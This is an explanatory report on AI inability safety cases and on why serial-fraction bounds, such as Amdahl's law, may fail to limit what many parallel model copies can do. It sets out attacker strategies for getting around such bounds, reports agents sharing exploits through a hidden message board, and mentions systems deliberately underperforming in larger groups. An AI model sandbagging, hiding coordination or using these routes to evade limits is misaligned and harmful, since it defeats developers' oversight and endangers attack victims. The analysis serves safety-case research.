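# Serial-fraction bounds in AI inability safety cases and how they fail

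## Inability safety cases and the problem of many copies

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear, rail, aviation and defence industries rely on safety cases, and AI developers and governments have recently begun to adapt them to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The simplest kind of AI safety case is the inability argument, which rests on the model being unable to cause some serious harm even without safeguards.

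The evidence for an inability argument comes mostly from tests of a single instance (one running copy of the model) or a small team of instances. A model in use can run as thousands of instances at once, which together might manage what one cannot. One response is to examine the structure of the dangerous task. If some of its steps must happen in sequence, extra instances can shorten the task only so far, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit.

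### From harm scenario to test result

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the safety arguments a developer might offer into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). An inability argument has to hold in any setting, even for AI systems on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources.

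The argument starts from an unacceptable outcome, such as terrorists developing a biological weapon with a model's help. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists strategies that could lead to that outcome. Trying the strategies for real would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are substitute tests chosen so that a model that fails them should also be unable to carry out the dangerous activity. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the outcome is that AI systems steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a more powerful system with harmful aims. The strategy is to break into the developer's servers over the network, and the proxy task is to identify weaknesses in authentication, given the relevant information.

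If a model fails a test, that alone proves little, because the model may be able to do more than it shows. The developer therefore fine-tunes the model on human demonstrations of the task, and must argue that this training brings out whatever ability the model has. The developer must also argue that the model will not acquire the missing ability after release, and that the red team is roughly as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies. This last claim is hard to justify, because people keep finding better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), and no red team will find the best version for every task. Clymer and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task.

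*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this pattern to cyberattacks. Its top-level objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It breaks this risk down into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a string of text hidden in a target system. The developer tests the model on these challenges, either alone or with human testers using it, and compares the scores with what non-experts and apprentices achieve unaided. Testing can concentrate on the easiest risk models, since a model too weak for simple attacks is unlikely to manage harder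 ones.

The template also defines terms for analysing such an argument. A claim is a statement about the world, and broad claims are broken down into narrower ones until evidence can settle them. For example, nobody can directly check the claim that a model is poor at finding vulnerabilities, so the developer substitutes the narrower claim that the model fails a particular suite of vulnerability-finding tests. This substitution is valid only if the tests resemble real conditions. An assumption like this, which must hold for a step in the safety case to be valid, is called a side-claim. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or unsupported. One defeater that Goemans and colleagues list is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Outside validation of the choice of tasks would partly address this.

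Developers seldom write out the whole argument, but the reasoning is common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which summarises a template the institute co-wrote, notes that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. Developers were still making such claims in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but places it below the threshold for novel ones. Tests can also become too easy to support an inability claim. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, the company based its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey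 of 16 staff, because the model had already saturated most of the relevant tests.

### What tests of one instance leave open

Running a copy of a model costs much less than training it. The cost of training grows with the model's size and the amount of training data, whereas the cost of running the model for a given length of text depends mainly on its size. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that, as a result, the more a developer spends on training by enlarging the model and its data, the more copies the same budget could run in parallel. Someone who steals the weights is not bound by a usage policy and can run as many copies as the available hardware allows.

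Clymer and colleagues divide the risk from large numbers of AI systems into two parts. The first is that each system is another chance for something to go wrong. If each of *n* systems had an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 63 per cent for a thousand systems with a one-in-a-thousand chance each. They reject this model as naive, partly because a developer who catches one failed attempt will react, for instance by withdrawing every system until a new review. That argument is reasonable for a model its developer monitors, but it does not apply to stolen copies, which the developer cannot withdraw.

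Systems can also combine their efforts. Clymer and colleagues compare this with the Apollo missions, which no individual could have carried out, and suggest that many AI systems might develop a biological weapon by sharing insights even if none could do it alone. The usual method of testing fails here because it would be very hard, for example, to fine-tune a thousand systems to coordinate the takeover of a mock company. Clymer and colleagues instead propose measuring the quality of the research that groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 systems produce, to see how fast it improves as the groups grow. The systems might deliberately underperform in larger groups, though checking a random sample of their outputs could expose blatant cases.

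Published tests have stayed well short of this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how developers ran their evaluations. It records few parallel attempts: five at long-form virology questions, twelve at capture-the-flag challenges, and often just one at tasks that test a model's ability to improve itself. For multiple-choice questions about biological risk, one developer reported the consensus of 32 answers. These figures describe repeated tries at the same problem, with no division of labour.

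Little had changed a year later, in August 2026, when Anderson reported in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do. Almost none of the system cards report tests of groups. The exceptions Anderson names are Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market in which AI-run businesses compete, and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

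There is already some reason to think the omission matters. During a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents shared exploits through a hidden message board, and Anderson argues that the attack might have failed without this sharing. But in an Anthropic experiment that Anderson also cites, coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents did for the same amount of text processed. Using more agents in that setting seems to have added labour and speed but not skill. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where an attacker gains by doing many things before the defenders respond.

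More testing would help, but it is unlikely to settle the matter soon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved questions how to infer real-world effects from capability tests where many agents interact. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which runs such agents, acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty" about their interactions at scale. A developer who wants an inability argument to cover thousands of instances therefore needs some reason other than a direct test to think that adding instances will not add much capability.

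### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl supplied a candidate in a 1967 conference paper about machines with many processors. Consider a program that first lists the files on a disk and then processes each file. Many processors can share the second step, but they have to wait for the list. However many processors the machine has, the program takes at least as long as making the list.

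Put in terms of AI instances, the law reads:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

- **N** is the number of instances.
- **s** is the serial fraction, the share of a task's single-worker time that goes on steps which cannot overlap with others. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **S** is the speedup, the time one instance needs for the task divided by the time N instances need.

To derive the formula, suppose one instance needs time T for the whole task. The serial steps take sT regardless of the number of instances. The remaining steps take one instance (1 − s)T, or N instances (1 − s)T/N if they share the work perfectly. The total time for N instances is therefore sT + (1 − s)T/N. Dividing T by that total gives the speedup, and T cancels out.

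If a task would take one instance 1,000 hours and its serial fraction is 0.1, the serial steps take 100 hours and the rest takes 900.

| Instances | Serial steps (hours) | Shared steps (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 190 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 109 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 100.9 | 9.9 |

The first nine extra instances save 810 hours, but going from 100 instances to 1,000 saves only about eight. The speedup never reaches 10, however many instances are added, because the 100 serial hours always remain. In general, the speedup stays below 1/s. A serial bound is the claim that a task has such a ceiling.

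The ceiling on speedup depends only on the serial fraction, s. If half the task is serial, no team can work more than twice as fast as one instance. If a hundredth is serial, the ceiling is 100, and 1,000 instances already reach a speedup of about 91. A developer who estimates s at 0.1 when it is really 0.01 understates the ceiling tenfold.

Researchers have begun to apply Amdahl's law to AI systems. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats AI agents as the processors and human judgement about the novel parts of a task as the serial fraction. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) uses the law to predict how much a team of agents gains from extra members. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a study of problems that resist parallel computation, presents the law as a hard upper limit on what parallelism can achieve.

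Suppose a developer can show in a safety case that a dangerous task would take one instance ten years of working time, and that a tenth of this time goes on steps that must be done one after another. Then even a million instances would need at least a year, so evidence about one instance would support a conclusion about any number of them.

### Whether any safety case says so

No known published safety case states this premise outright. Clymer and colleagues address the problem of many copies directly. They propose monitoring communication between systems and measuring the returns to larger groups, but neither proposal sets an upper limit in advance. The template from Goemans and colleagues contains no claim about how many copies an attacker runs or the order in which the steps of an attack must happen. They leave the question of how AI might enable larger or more frequent attacks to further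 research.

Developers' own reports do not feature the premise prominently either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight headline claims about misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight concerns serial steps.

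The closest published reasoning comes from economics. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, asks what happens to the pace of research once AI systems can do it and the number of "researchers" explodes. If a robot factory wants to make robots more cheaply, its productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers it adds. The engineers must find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and with today's tools adding more engineers cannot eliminate the time those rounds take. AI research has the same constraint because training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones.

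That is the core of a serial bound, but Trammell uses it to study how fast technology might advance, and concludes that limits on parallel work could slow an explosion in AI capabilities. Trammell does not argue that they must, and allows that better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, might let engineers run their tests in parallel. A safety case needs a narrower and firmer premise: that a particular harmful task has serial steps, that they take a known share of the time, and that an attacker cannot get around them. Informal arguments about the speed of AI progress often use Amdahl's law much as Trammell does. The explicit safety argument is reconstructed from that informal reasoning, and no developer has yet had to defend its side-claims in public.

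## The argument step by step, and what the speedup formula leaves out

A developer who wants to use a serial bound to extend a test result from one instance to thousands would have to defend every premise behind it. The informal argument depends on five:

1. The task graph is fixed. A task graph lists the steps of a task and which steps must wait for which others. The attacker cannot replace it with one that involves less waiting.
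2. The developer has correctly identified the serial steps in the graph.
3. Only one route leads to the goal.
4. Each serial step takes a fixed time.
5. The harm depends on finishing fast.

If the first four hold, the serial steps add up to a minimum time that adding instances cannot shorten. If the fifth also holds and the minimum is long enough, the attacker fails. If the attacker can wait that long, the serial steps only delay the attack.

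Each premise is a side-claim that can fail while the others hold. A developer might describe the best-known method correctly but overlook another, or an attacker might keep the method but buy a faster machine for its slowest step. Clymer and colleagues already ask the red team to list the strategies open to an attacker. For a serial bound, the red team would also have to find the fastest way to carry out each one.

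### Tasks paced by physical processes

The argument is most convincing when the serial steps are physical processes that extra workers cannot speed up. The standard example, from Frederick Brooks's book on managing software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Much of laboratory science is similar. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that experiments on cells, animals and chemical processes are "limited by the speed of the physical world".

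Suppose a task needs six rounds of cell culture, each lasting a month, and each round's results determine the conditions for the next. The task then takes at least half a year. A thousand instances could plan every round carefully and analyse the results within minutes, but the cells would not grow any faster.

Trammell explains that an attacker doing AI research can't skip the rounds by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, because there are far too many possibilities. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with present-day hardware would require a device too big for light to have crossed since the universe began. Researchers make the search manageable by learning from earlier results, which is also why their experiments have to follow one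 another.

Even people who expect AI to advance science very quickly accept part of this argument. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to and from the shop and one hour spent inside. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, but no vehicle could cut it below the hour spent in the shop.

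The page then lists ways to shorten or avoid the wait for experiments. Researchers who reason better may find that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a faster test that is just as reliable. Many quick, unreliable tests run in parallel may be as informative as one slow test. Researchers may also be able to prepare for several outcomes and skip the test. GPS engineers did something similar when they programmed the satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not.

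Some of these workarounds require exceptional reasoning, and copying a weak model does not improve its reasoning. But running many unreliable tests, or preparing for ten outcomes instead of one, mainly takes labour, which copies can supply. The attacker may then run out of laboratory space before running out of copies.

### Work and depth

Amdahl's formula divides a task into a part that instances cannot share at all and a part that they can share perfectly. Few real tasks divide so neatly, and computer scientists have a more general description based on work and depth. The work, W, is the total time of all the steps, and the depth, D, is the time of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. *Why "Deep" Often Means "Slow"*, an essay on delays in AI systems, illustrates these with a university degree, in which the work is the number of courses a student has to take and the depth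 is the longest chain of prerequisites. A student who could take any number of courses at once would still need as many terms as the chain has courses.

For N instances, the time T satisfies

T ≥ max(W/N, D)

The instances need at least W/N time to do all the work, and they cannot finish before the longest chain is complete.

A project might start with two weeks of planning, followed by twenty prototypes that each take one instance three weeks and can't be split between instances. Comparing the prototypes then takes one week, and final testing takes four. The work is 2 + 60 + 1 + 4 = 67 weeks, and the depth is 2 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 10 weeks.

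| Instances | W/N (weeks) | D (weeks) | Lower bound (weeks) | Actual time (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 10 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 10 | 13.4 | 19 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With five or ten instances, the project takes longer than the lower bound because most of them sit idle during planning and testing. Brent proved a matching upper bound in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). If communication takes no time, N processors need at most D + (W − D)/N, which is 21.4 weeks for five instances in this example. *Cilk*, a paper by Blumofe, Joerg and colleagues on a system for running parallel programs, found that work and depth accurately model the performance of real applications.

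The speedup can never exceed W/D, which is 6.7 for this project. Amdahl's formula gives a looser limit of about 9.6, since planning, comparison and testing take 7 of the 67 weeks, a serial fraction of about 0.10. This limit is looser because the formula treats the 60 weeks of prototype-building as endlessly divisible, although no prototype can take less than three weeks. A developer who draws the whole task graph may therefore get a tighter bound than one who only estimates a serial fraction.

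However, the depth depends on the method, and another method for the same task may have less depth. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes a chain of 1,023 additions. If many workers add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, they finish in ten rounds. Brent proved a similar result for any arithmetic expression that combines n separate variables by addition, multiplication and division. With enough processors, the calculation takes about 4 log₂ n steps, however deeply its brackets are nested. For 1,024 variables that is about 40 steps, where a direct calculation might need 1,023. The shorter method can require up to ten times as many operations, but someone with thousands of spare instances can easily run them.

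Reorganising a task can reduce the work as well. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, points out that Amdahl's law applies only if the serial and parallel versions of a program take the same total number of steps. In Shi's counterexample, one worker sorts 1,000 items by comparing every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons. If ten workers each sort 100 items in the same way, each makes only 4,950 comparisons, and one of them can merge the ten lists with at most 9,000 more. The ten workers finish about 36 times as fast, though Amdahl's law allows ten workers at most a tenfold speedup, whatever the serial fraction. This happens because the single worker used a poor method and could also have split the list. A developer who times one instance using a poor method can likewise underestimate how much faster several instances could finish.

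Some depth comes from the AI system itself. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, produces one token (roughly a word), and starts again with that token added. *Why "Deep" Often Means "Slow"* shows how these steps multiply. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs a million layer computations in sequence, and an agent that needs 50 such answers in a row performs 50 million. The essay argues that these sequences often come from how engineers have organised the computation rather than from the question itself. Faster chips or a different design could reduce the delay, so a bound that depends on how long a model takes to think is less secure than one that depends on how long cells take to grow.

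### A cap on speedup is not a cap on time

A serial bound limits speedup, which is a ratio, but a safety case needs a limit on time. A tenfold speedup cuts a task that would take one instance 40 years to four years, and a task that would take one instance a year to about five weeks. A task with 10,000 years of work and a depth of ten years can be sped up a thousandfold, yet it still takes at least ten years. The size of the cap on speedup therefore does not determine whether a task is slow or fast.

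The ratio also stays the same when every step speeds up equally. If a new model does each step of the 40-year task twice as fast, the cap is still ten, but the minimum time falls from four years to two. Shi recommends assessing parallel programs by times instead of percentages. The equivalent in a safety case is to give the depth in months or years and explain why nobody can shorten it.

Percentages are also risky because a small error in a small serial fraction can change the cap greatly. Cutting s from 10 per cent to 2 per cent raises the cap from 10 to 50. In the 40-year task, this would happen if 3.2 of the four serial years turned out to be work that instances could share. The developer would have misjudged only 8 per cent of the total work, but the minimum time would fall from four years to less than ten months.

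Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, calculated how steeply the speedup on a machine with 1,024 processors falls as the serial fraction grows. With no serial work the speedup is 1,024. It falls to 91 if 1 per cent of the work is serial, to 48 at 2 per cent and to 24 at 4 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether 1 or 4 per cent of a complicated attack is serial, and the predicted speedup varies almost fourfold across that range.

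### Bigger jobs in the same time

Gustafson's main point was that people seldom use a larger machine to do the same job faster; they take on a bigger job. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson and colleagues ran three scientific programs on the 1,024-processor machine. One calculated stresses in a beam, and the others simulated surface waves and unstable fluid flow. They reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016, with serial fractions between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. With those fractions, Amdahl's formula seems to allow speedups of only about 110 to 200.

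The group had made the problems larger to suit the machine. A simulation with a finer grid involves much more parallel work, but loading the program and similar serial steps take about as long as before. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and let the size of the problem grow. If a run on N processors takes one unit of time and spends a share s of it on serial steps, a single processor would need s + (1 − s)N for the same job. The speedup, in a formula that Gustafson credits to a colleague, E. Barsis, is

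S = N − s(N − 1)

For s = 0.1 and N = 1,000 this gives about 900. Amdahl's formula gives 9.9 for the same two numbers.

The formulas are consistent, because s has a different meaning in each. Amdahl's s is the serial share of the time one processor would take, while Gustafson's is the serial share of the parallel run's time. Shi shows how to convert one into the other. If ten processors take ten seconds, of which six are serial, one processor would need 6 + 4 × 10 = 46 seconds. The serial share is therefore 60 per cent of the parallel run but only 13 per cent of the single-processor run. With its own value of s, each formula gives a speedup of 4.6.

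This matters for how a developer estimates the serial fraction. Suppose the developer watches 1,000 agents at work and finds that for a tenth of the elapsed time, all but one of them are waiting. If the agents are fully busy for the rest of the time, they are already working 900 times as fast as one agent would, and Amdahl's serial fraction for the job is about 0.01 per cent. Entering 0.1 in Amdahl's formula would wrongly imply that the speedup can never reach ten.

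In an attack, a bigger job can mean more victims. Suppose an attacker needs one week to prepare an intrusion method, and an instance then needs nine weeks to break into each organisation. With 1,000 instances working on 1,000 organisations at once, the whole campaign takes ten weeks. One instance would need 9,001 weeks, or more than 170 years. The week of preparation delays the first intrusion but barely limits how many there are.

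*Why "Deep" Often Means "Slow"* distinguishes latency, the time one job takes from start to finish, from throughput, the number of jobs finished in a given period. A serial bound limits only latency. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes a related point that extra agents can solve more routine problems in the same time, even where they cannot solve a novel problem faster. For harms that add up, such as fraud or extortion, the damage depends largely on the number of attacks, so a serial bound offers little reassurance. The bound is more useful where the attacker needs a single new result, such as the design of an unfamiliar weapon, and cannot act until it is finished.

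### Many attempts at once

Even where the attacker needs only one result, many instances can try for it separately. The chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is called coverage. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the coverage of k attempts is

C = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that all k independent attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001, one attempt almost certainly fails, but 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success. A developer who tested such a model 100 times would see no successes about 90 per cent of the time, and would need about 3,000 failures in a row to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p was below 0.001.

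Running separate attempts in parallel also shortens the time to a success. If each attempt lasts a month, a single instance will need 1,000 attempts on average, or about 83 years. With 5,000 instances, a success within the first month is very likely. Each attempt still takes a month and follows the same steps in the same order. But the 83 years consist almost entirely of failed attempts that could have run in parallel, so the depth of the task is only one month.

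An attacker benefits from coverage only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from a small language model to each of 500 mathematics problems. A single answer was correct about 27 per cent of the time. The most common answer was correct for 45 per cent of the problems, and at least one answer was correct for 88 per cent. Repeated attempts therefore added about 61 percentage points for someone who could check the answers, but only about 18 for someone who had to pick the most common one.

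An unreliable check helps an attacker less than it might seem. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) considers a case in which 1 per cent of proposals are correct and a checker accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Fewer than half of the proposals it accepts are correct. Checking is no obstacle when breaking into a computer, because intruders can tell at once whether they have got in. If the only reliable check is a slow laboratory experiment, the attacker may have time to test only a few candidates.

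Parallel attempts can also save time when every route succeeds eventually but nobody knows in advance which is quickest. Suppose each route takes between 2 and 10 years, with every duration in that range equally likely. One route takes 6 years on average. If k teams each follow an independent route, the expected time until the first one finishes is

2 + 8/(k + 1)

The formula follows from the probability that all k routes are still unfinished after t years, which is ((10 − t)/8)^k for t between 2 and 10. Integrating this over those eight years gives 8/(k + 1), and adding the first two years gives the expected time to the first finish. That time is 3.3 years with five routes and just under 2.1 with 100, although no step on any route has become faster.

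Computer scientists know this effect from programs whose running time depends on chance. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied running many copies of such a program at once and stopping when the first one finds the answer. They derived the expected speedup from the distribution of a single copy's running times. In one of their examples, every run takes at least 100 units of time, plus a random extra time that averages 1,000. One copy takes 1,100 units on average and no copy can take less than 100, so the speedup can approach 11 but never reach it. Without the minimum, N copies would be N times as fast. The predictions matched actual runs very well on up to 100 processor cores and were about 20 per cent off at 256.

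With many attempts, then, the shortest possible route sets the limit on time. A developer who knows only that typical projects of some kind take six years has very little evidence about how long the luckiest of several hundred would take. The developer would need to show that every route, even an unlikely one, takes at least some minimum time.

### When attempts fail together

Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but instances of one model share the same training and often the same blind spots. Trammell argues that in automated research, even if every instance of a model were as clever as Einstein, they would largely share the same biases, and that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins.

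*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a model always answers half of a set of questions correctly and can never answer the other half. Its average success rate is 1/2, so the formula for independent attempts predicts that two attempts will cover 3/4 of the questions. Actual coverage stays at 1/2 because a second attempt never helps. Bay and Yearick prove that applying the formula to an average success rate always gives an upper limit on coverage. If the chance of success varies from problem to problem, actual coverage with more than one attempt is always lower than this limit.

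The difference can be large when success is rare. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model can do a dangerous task at all, and that if it can, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. Averaged over both possibilities, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, as in the earlier example. But 5,000 attempts now have only a 10 per cent chance of producing a success, compared with 99.3 per cent before. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* states the general rule that coverage approaches one minus the probability that the chance of success is exactly zero as the number of attempts grows.

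To rely on such a limit in an inability argument, the developer has to show that the task is probably impossible for the model, which is what the safety case was meant to establish. The developer cannot tell from a run of failed tests whether the model's chance of success is zero or just very small. If the chance is small but not zero, the model will eventually succeed given enough attempts.

In one study of a coding agent, retries helped much less than they would have if attempts were independent. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) analysed the agent's repeated runs on 500 software problems. The agent solved 59.7 per cent of them with one attempt and 70.0 per cent with up to four. If every attempt at every problem had had an independent 59.7 per cent chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 97 per cent. The average cost per problem solved was $0.70 with one attempt, but each extra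 problem solved by allowing a fourth attempt cost about $10.

Four attempts are very few, however. Bay and Yearick also examined logs in which a model with 8 billion parameters tried each of a set of competition mathematics problems 10,000 times. A single attempt succeeded 27 per cent of the time on average, but the model solved 98 per cent of the problems at least once. Differences in difficulty slowed the rise in the share of problems solved, but that share still came close to 100 per cent. In separate data from repeated runs of another model, they found that attempts at the same problem were almost independent once the problem's difficulty was taken into account.

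One way to allow for correlation is to replace the number of attempts, k, with a smaller "effective" number. The usual formula is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts. The result never exceeds 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.1, even a million attempts would count as only about ten. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, uses the formula as a rule of thumb and calls it crude.

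The formula is valid for estimating an average success rate, but *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows that it does not give coverage. The paper constructs two cases in which the average success rate and the correlation are both 0.1. In one, coverage approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase, and in the other it stops at about 53 per cent. Putting ten effective attempts into the coverage formula gives 65 per cent, which is wrong for both. A developer using this shortcut could therefore seriously underestimate what many attempts can achieve.

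An attacker could try to make the attempts less alike by using several different models. This helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as judges of the same items and found that their errors overlapped so much that their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, which would almost never happen with independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or underlying design. Both papers measured agreement on questions with fixed answers, so they are weaker evidence about long projects in which instances can choose different methods.

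Correlation between routes similarly reduces the time saved by trying several at once. In the earlier example, five routes each take between 2 and 10 years. Suppose there is an even chance that they all face the same obstacle and take equally long. If they do, the expected finish is 6 years, the same as for a single route. If they do not, it is 3.3 years as before. The overall average is about 4.7 years, and adding more routes could never bring it below 4. But in the half of cases without a shared obstacle, an attacker with enough routes would finish in little more than two years, and a developer who had relied on the four-year average would be unprepared.

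## Evidence from computations designed to be sequential

An attacker can get around a serial bound by finding another method or by splitting a step that looked indivisible. Cryptographers have tried to design computations that rule out both. They choose every step, publish the whole procedure and let anyone try to complete it faster. A serial bound should be strongest for these computations, because the steps of a real project weren't designed to resist being sped up.

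### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

In 1996, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner looked for a way to lock a message for a chosen length of time. Making people guess an encryption key would not guarantee that delay, because N computers can guess N times as fast as one. They needed a calculation whose steps had to be done one after another, so they chose repeated squaring.

Rivest (2019) describes the puzzle's design in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. The puzzle-setter multiplies two large primes to get a number n, and publishes n and a number of steps, t. The solver squares 2, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then squares that remainder, and so on, t times in all. The final remainder is 2^(2^t) mod n. Each squaring needs the remainder from the one before, so the squarings can't be divided among several computers and done at the same time.

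The setter also needs the answer to lock the message, and can find it with a shortcut that depends on knowing the two primes. For example, if n = 143, which is 11 × 13, and t = 10, the solver squares ten times to find 2^1,024 mod 143. The setter knows that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 60 powers, because 60 is the smallest number divisible by both 11 − 1 and 13 − 1. Since 1,024 is 17 × 60 + 4, the answer is the same as for 2^4, which is 16.

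In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, LCS35, which required about 80 trillion squarings with an n of about 2,048 bits. The setter, who knows the factors of n, can use the shortcut and needs only about 2,100 squarings, so the depth of the task (the length of its longest chain of steps) depends on what the solver knows. *Time Capsule*, a write-up from a 2019 capture-the-flag contest, describes a puzzle of the same form in which the solver factored n and skipped the squarings.

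Rivest wanted LCS35 to last another 35 years. His 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, explained the estimate. A computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 of these squarings a second. He assumed that speeds would rise by 22 per cent a year until 2012 and by 7.5 per cent a year after that, and that the solver would keep moving to faster machines.

The programmer Bernard Fabrot found the answer on 15 April 2019, after three years and three months of computing on one ordinary desktop processor. A separate team led by Simon Peffers finished on 10 May after two months. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the team ran a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular job. The table compares Rivest's assumptions with the average speeds that these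 times imply.

| Case | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 845 years |
| Rivest's assumed speed for 2019 | about 66,000 | 38 years |
| Fabrot | about 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Peffers's team | about 15 million | 2 months |

Both solvers did all the squarings in order, so the step count was correct. The time estimate failed because each squaring became much faster than Rivest had predicted. He had allowed for a 65-fold gain in speed over 35 years, but after 20 years the FPGA was about 5,000 times as fast as the 1999 computer.

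Part of the explanation is that most of the work inside each squaring can be done in parallel, even though the squarings themselves must be done in order. Multiplying two 2,048-bit numbers involves about four million products of single bits. A circuit can compute these products at the same time and then add them in a tree, summing them in pairs, then summing the results in pairs, until one number remains.

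The failed premise was that each serial step takes a fixed time. Faster inference could make it false for an AI model's steps too.

Rivest left far more room for error in the replacement puzzle. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that it requires 2^56 squarings with a 3,072-bit n. That is about 900 times as many squarings as before, and they would take 150 years at the speed of Peffers's team. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* predicts only that the puzzle will last at least 15 years.

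### MinRoot and the shortcut through its steps

Whoever sets the LCS35 puzzle can skip the wait, which is a drawback for public use. Cryptographers have since designed verifiable delay functions, which should take everyone a set time to compute, even on a huge number of processors, but whose results anyone can check quickly.

One use of delay functions is to draw lots fairly on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. On the Ethereum blockchain, 32 participants each contribute a random value in turn, and the combined values decide who will add later entries to the ledger. The last contributor can try many values and submit the one with the most favourable result. A delay function would prevent this if nobody could work out the result before the deadline for contributions.

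The delay function MinRoot, which Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari proposed in 2022, repeats a simple round about a trillion (2^40) times. The slow part of each round is taking a fifth root modulo a prime p of about 256 bits, which means finding a number whose fifth power leaves a given remainder after division by p. The standard method raises that remainder to a very large power, which takes about 254 squarings in a row. Checking the root takes only three multiplications. A chip that the company Supranational built for the purpose completes a round in 230 nanoseconds, so the trillion rounds take about 70 hours.

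MinRoot's designers claimed that an adversary with up to 2^128 processors could not more than double the speed, even after up to 2^128 MinRoot calls of preparation. The claim assumes both that nobody can skip rounds and that nobody can take a root much faster by using many processors.

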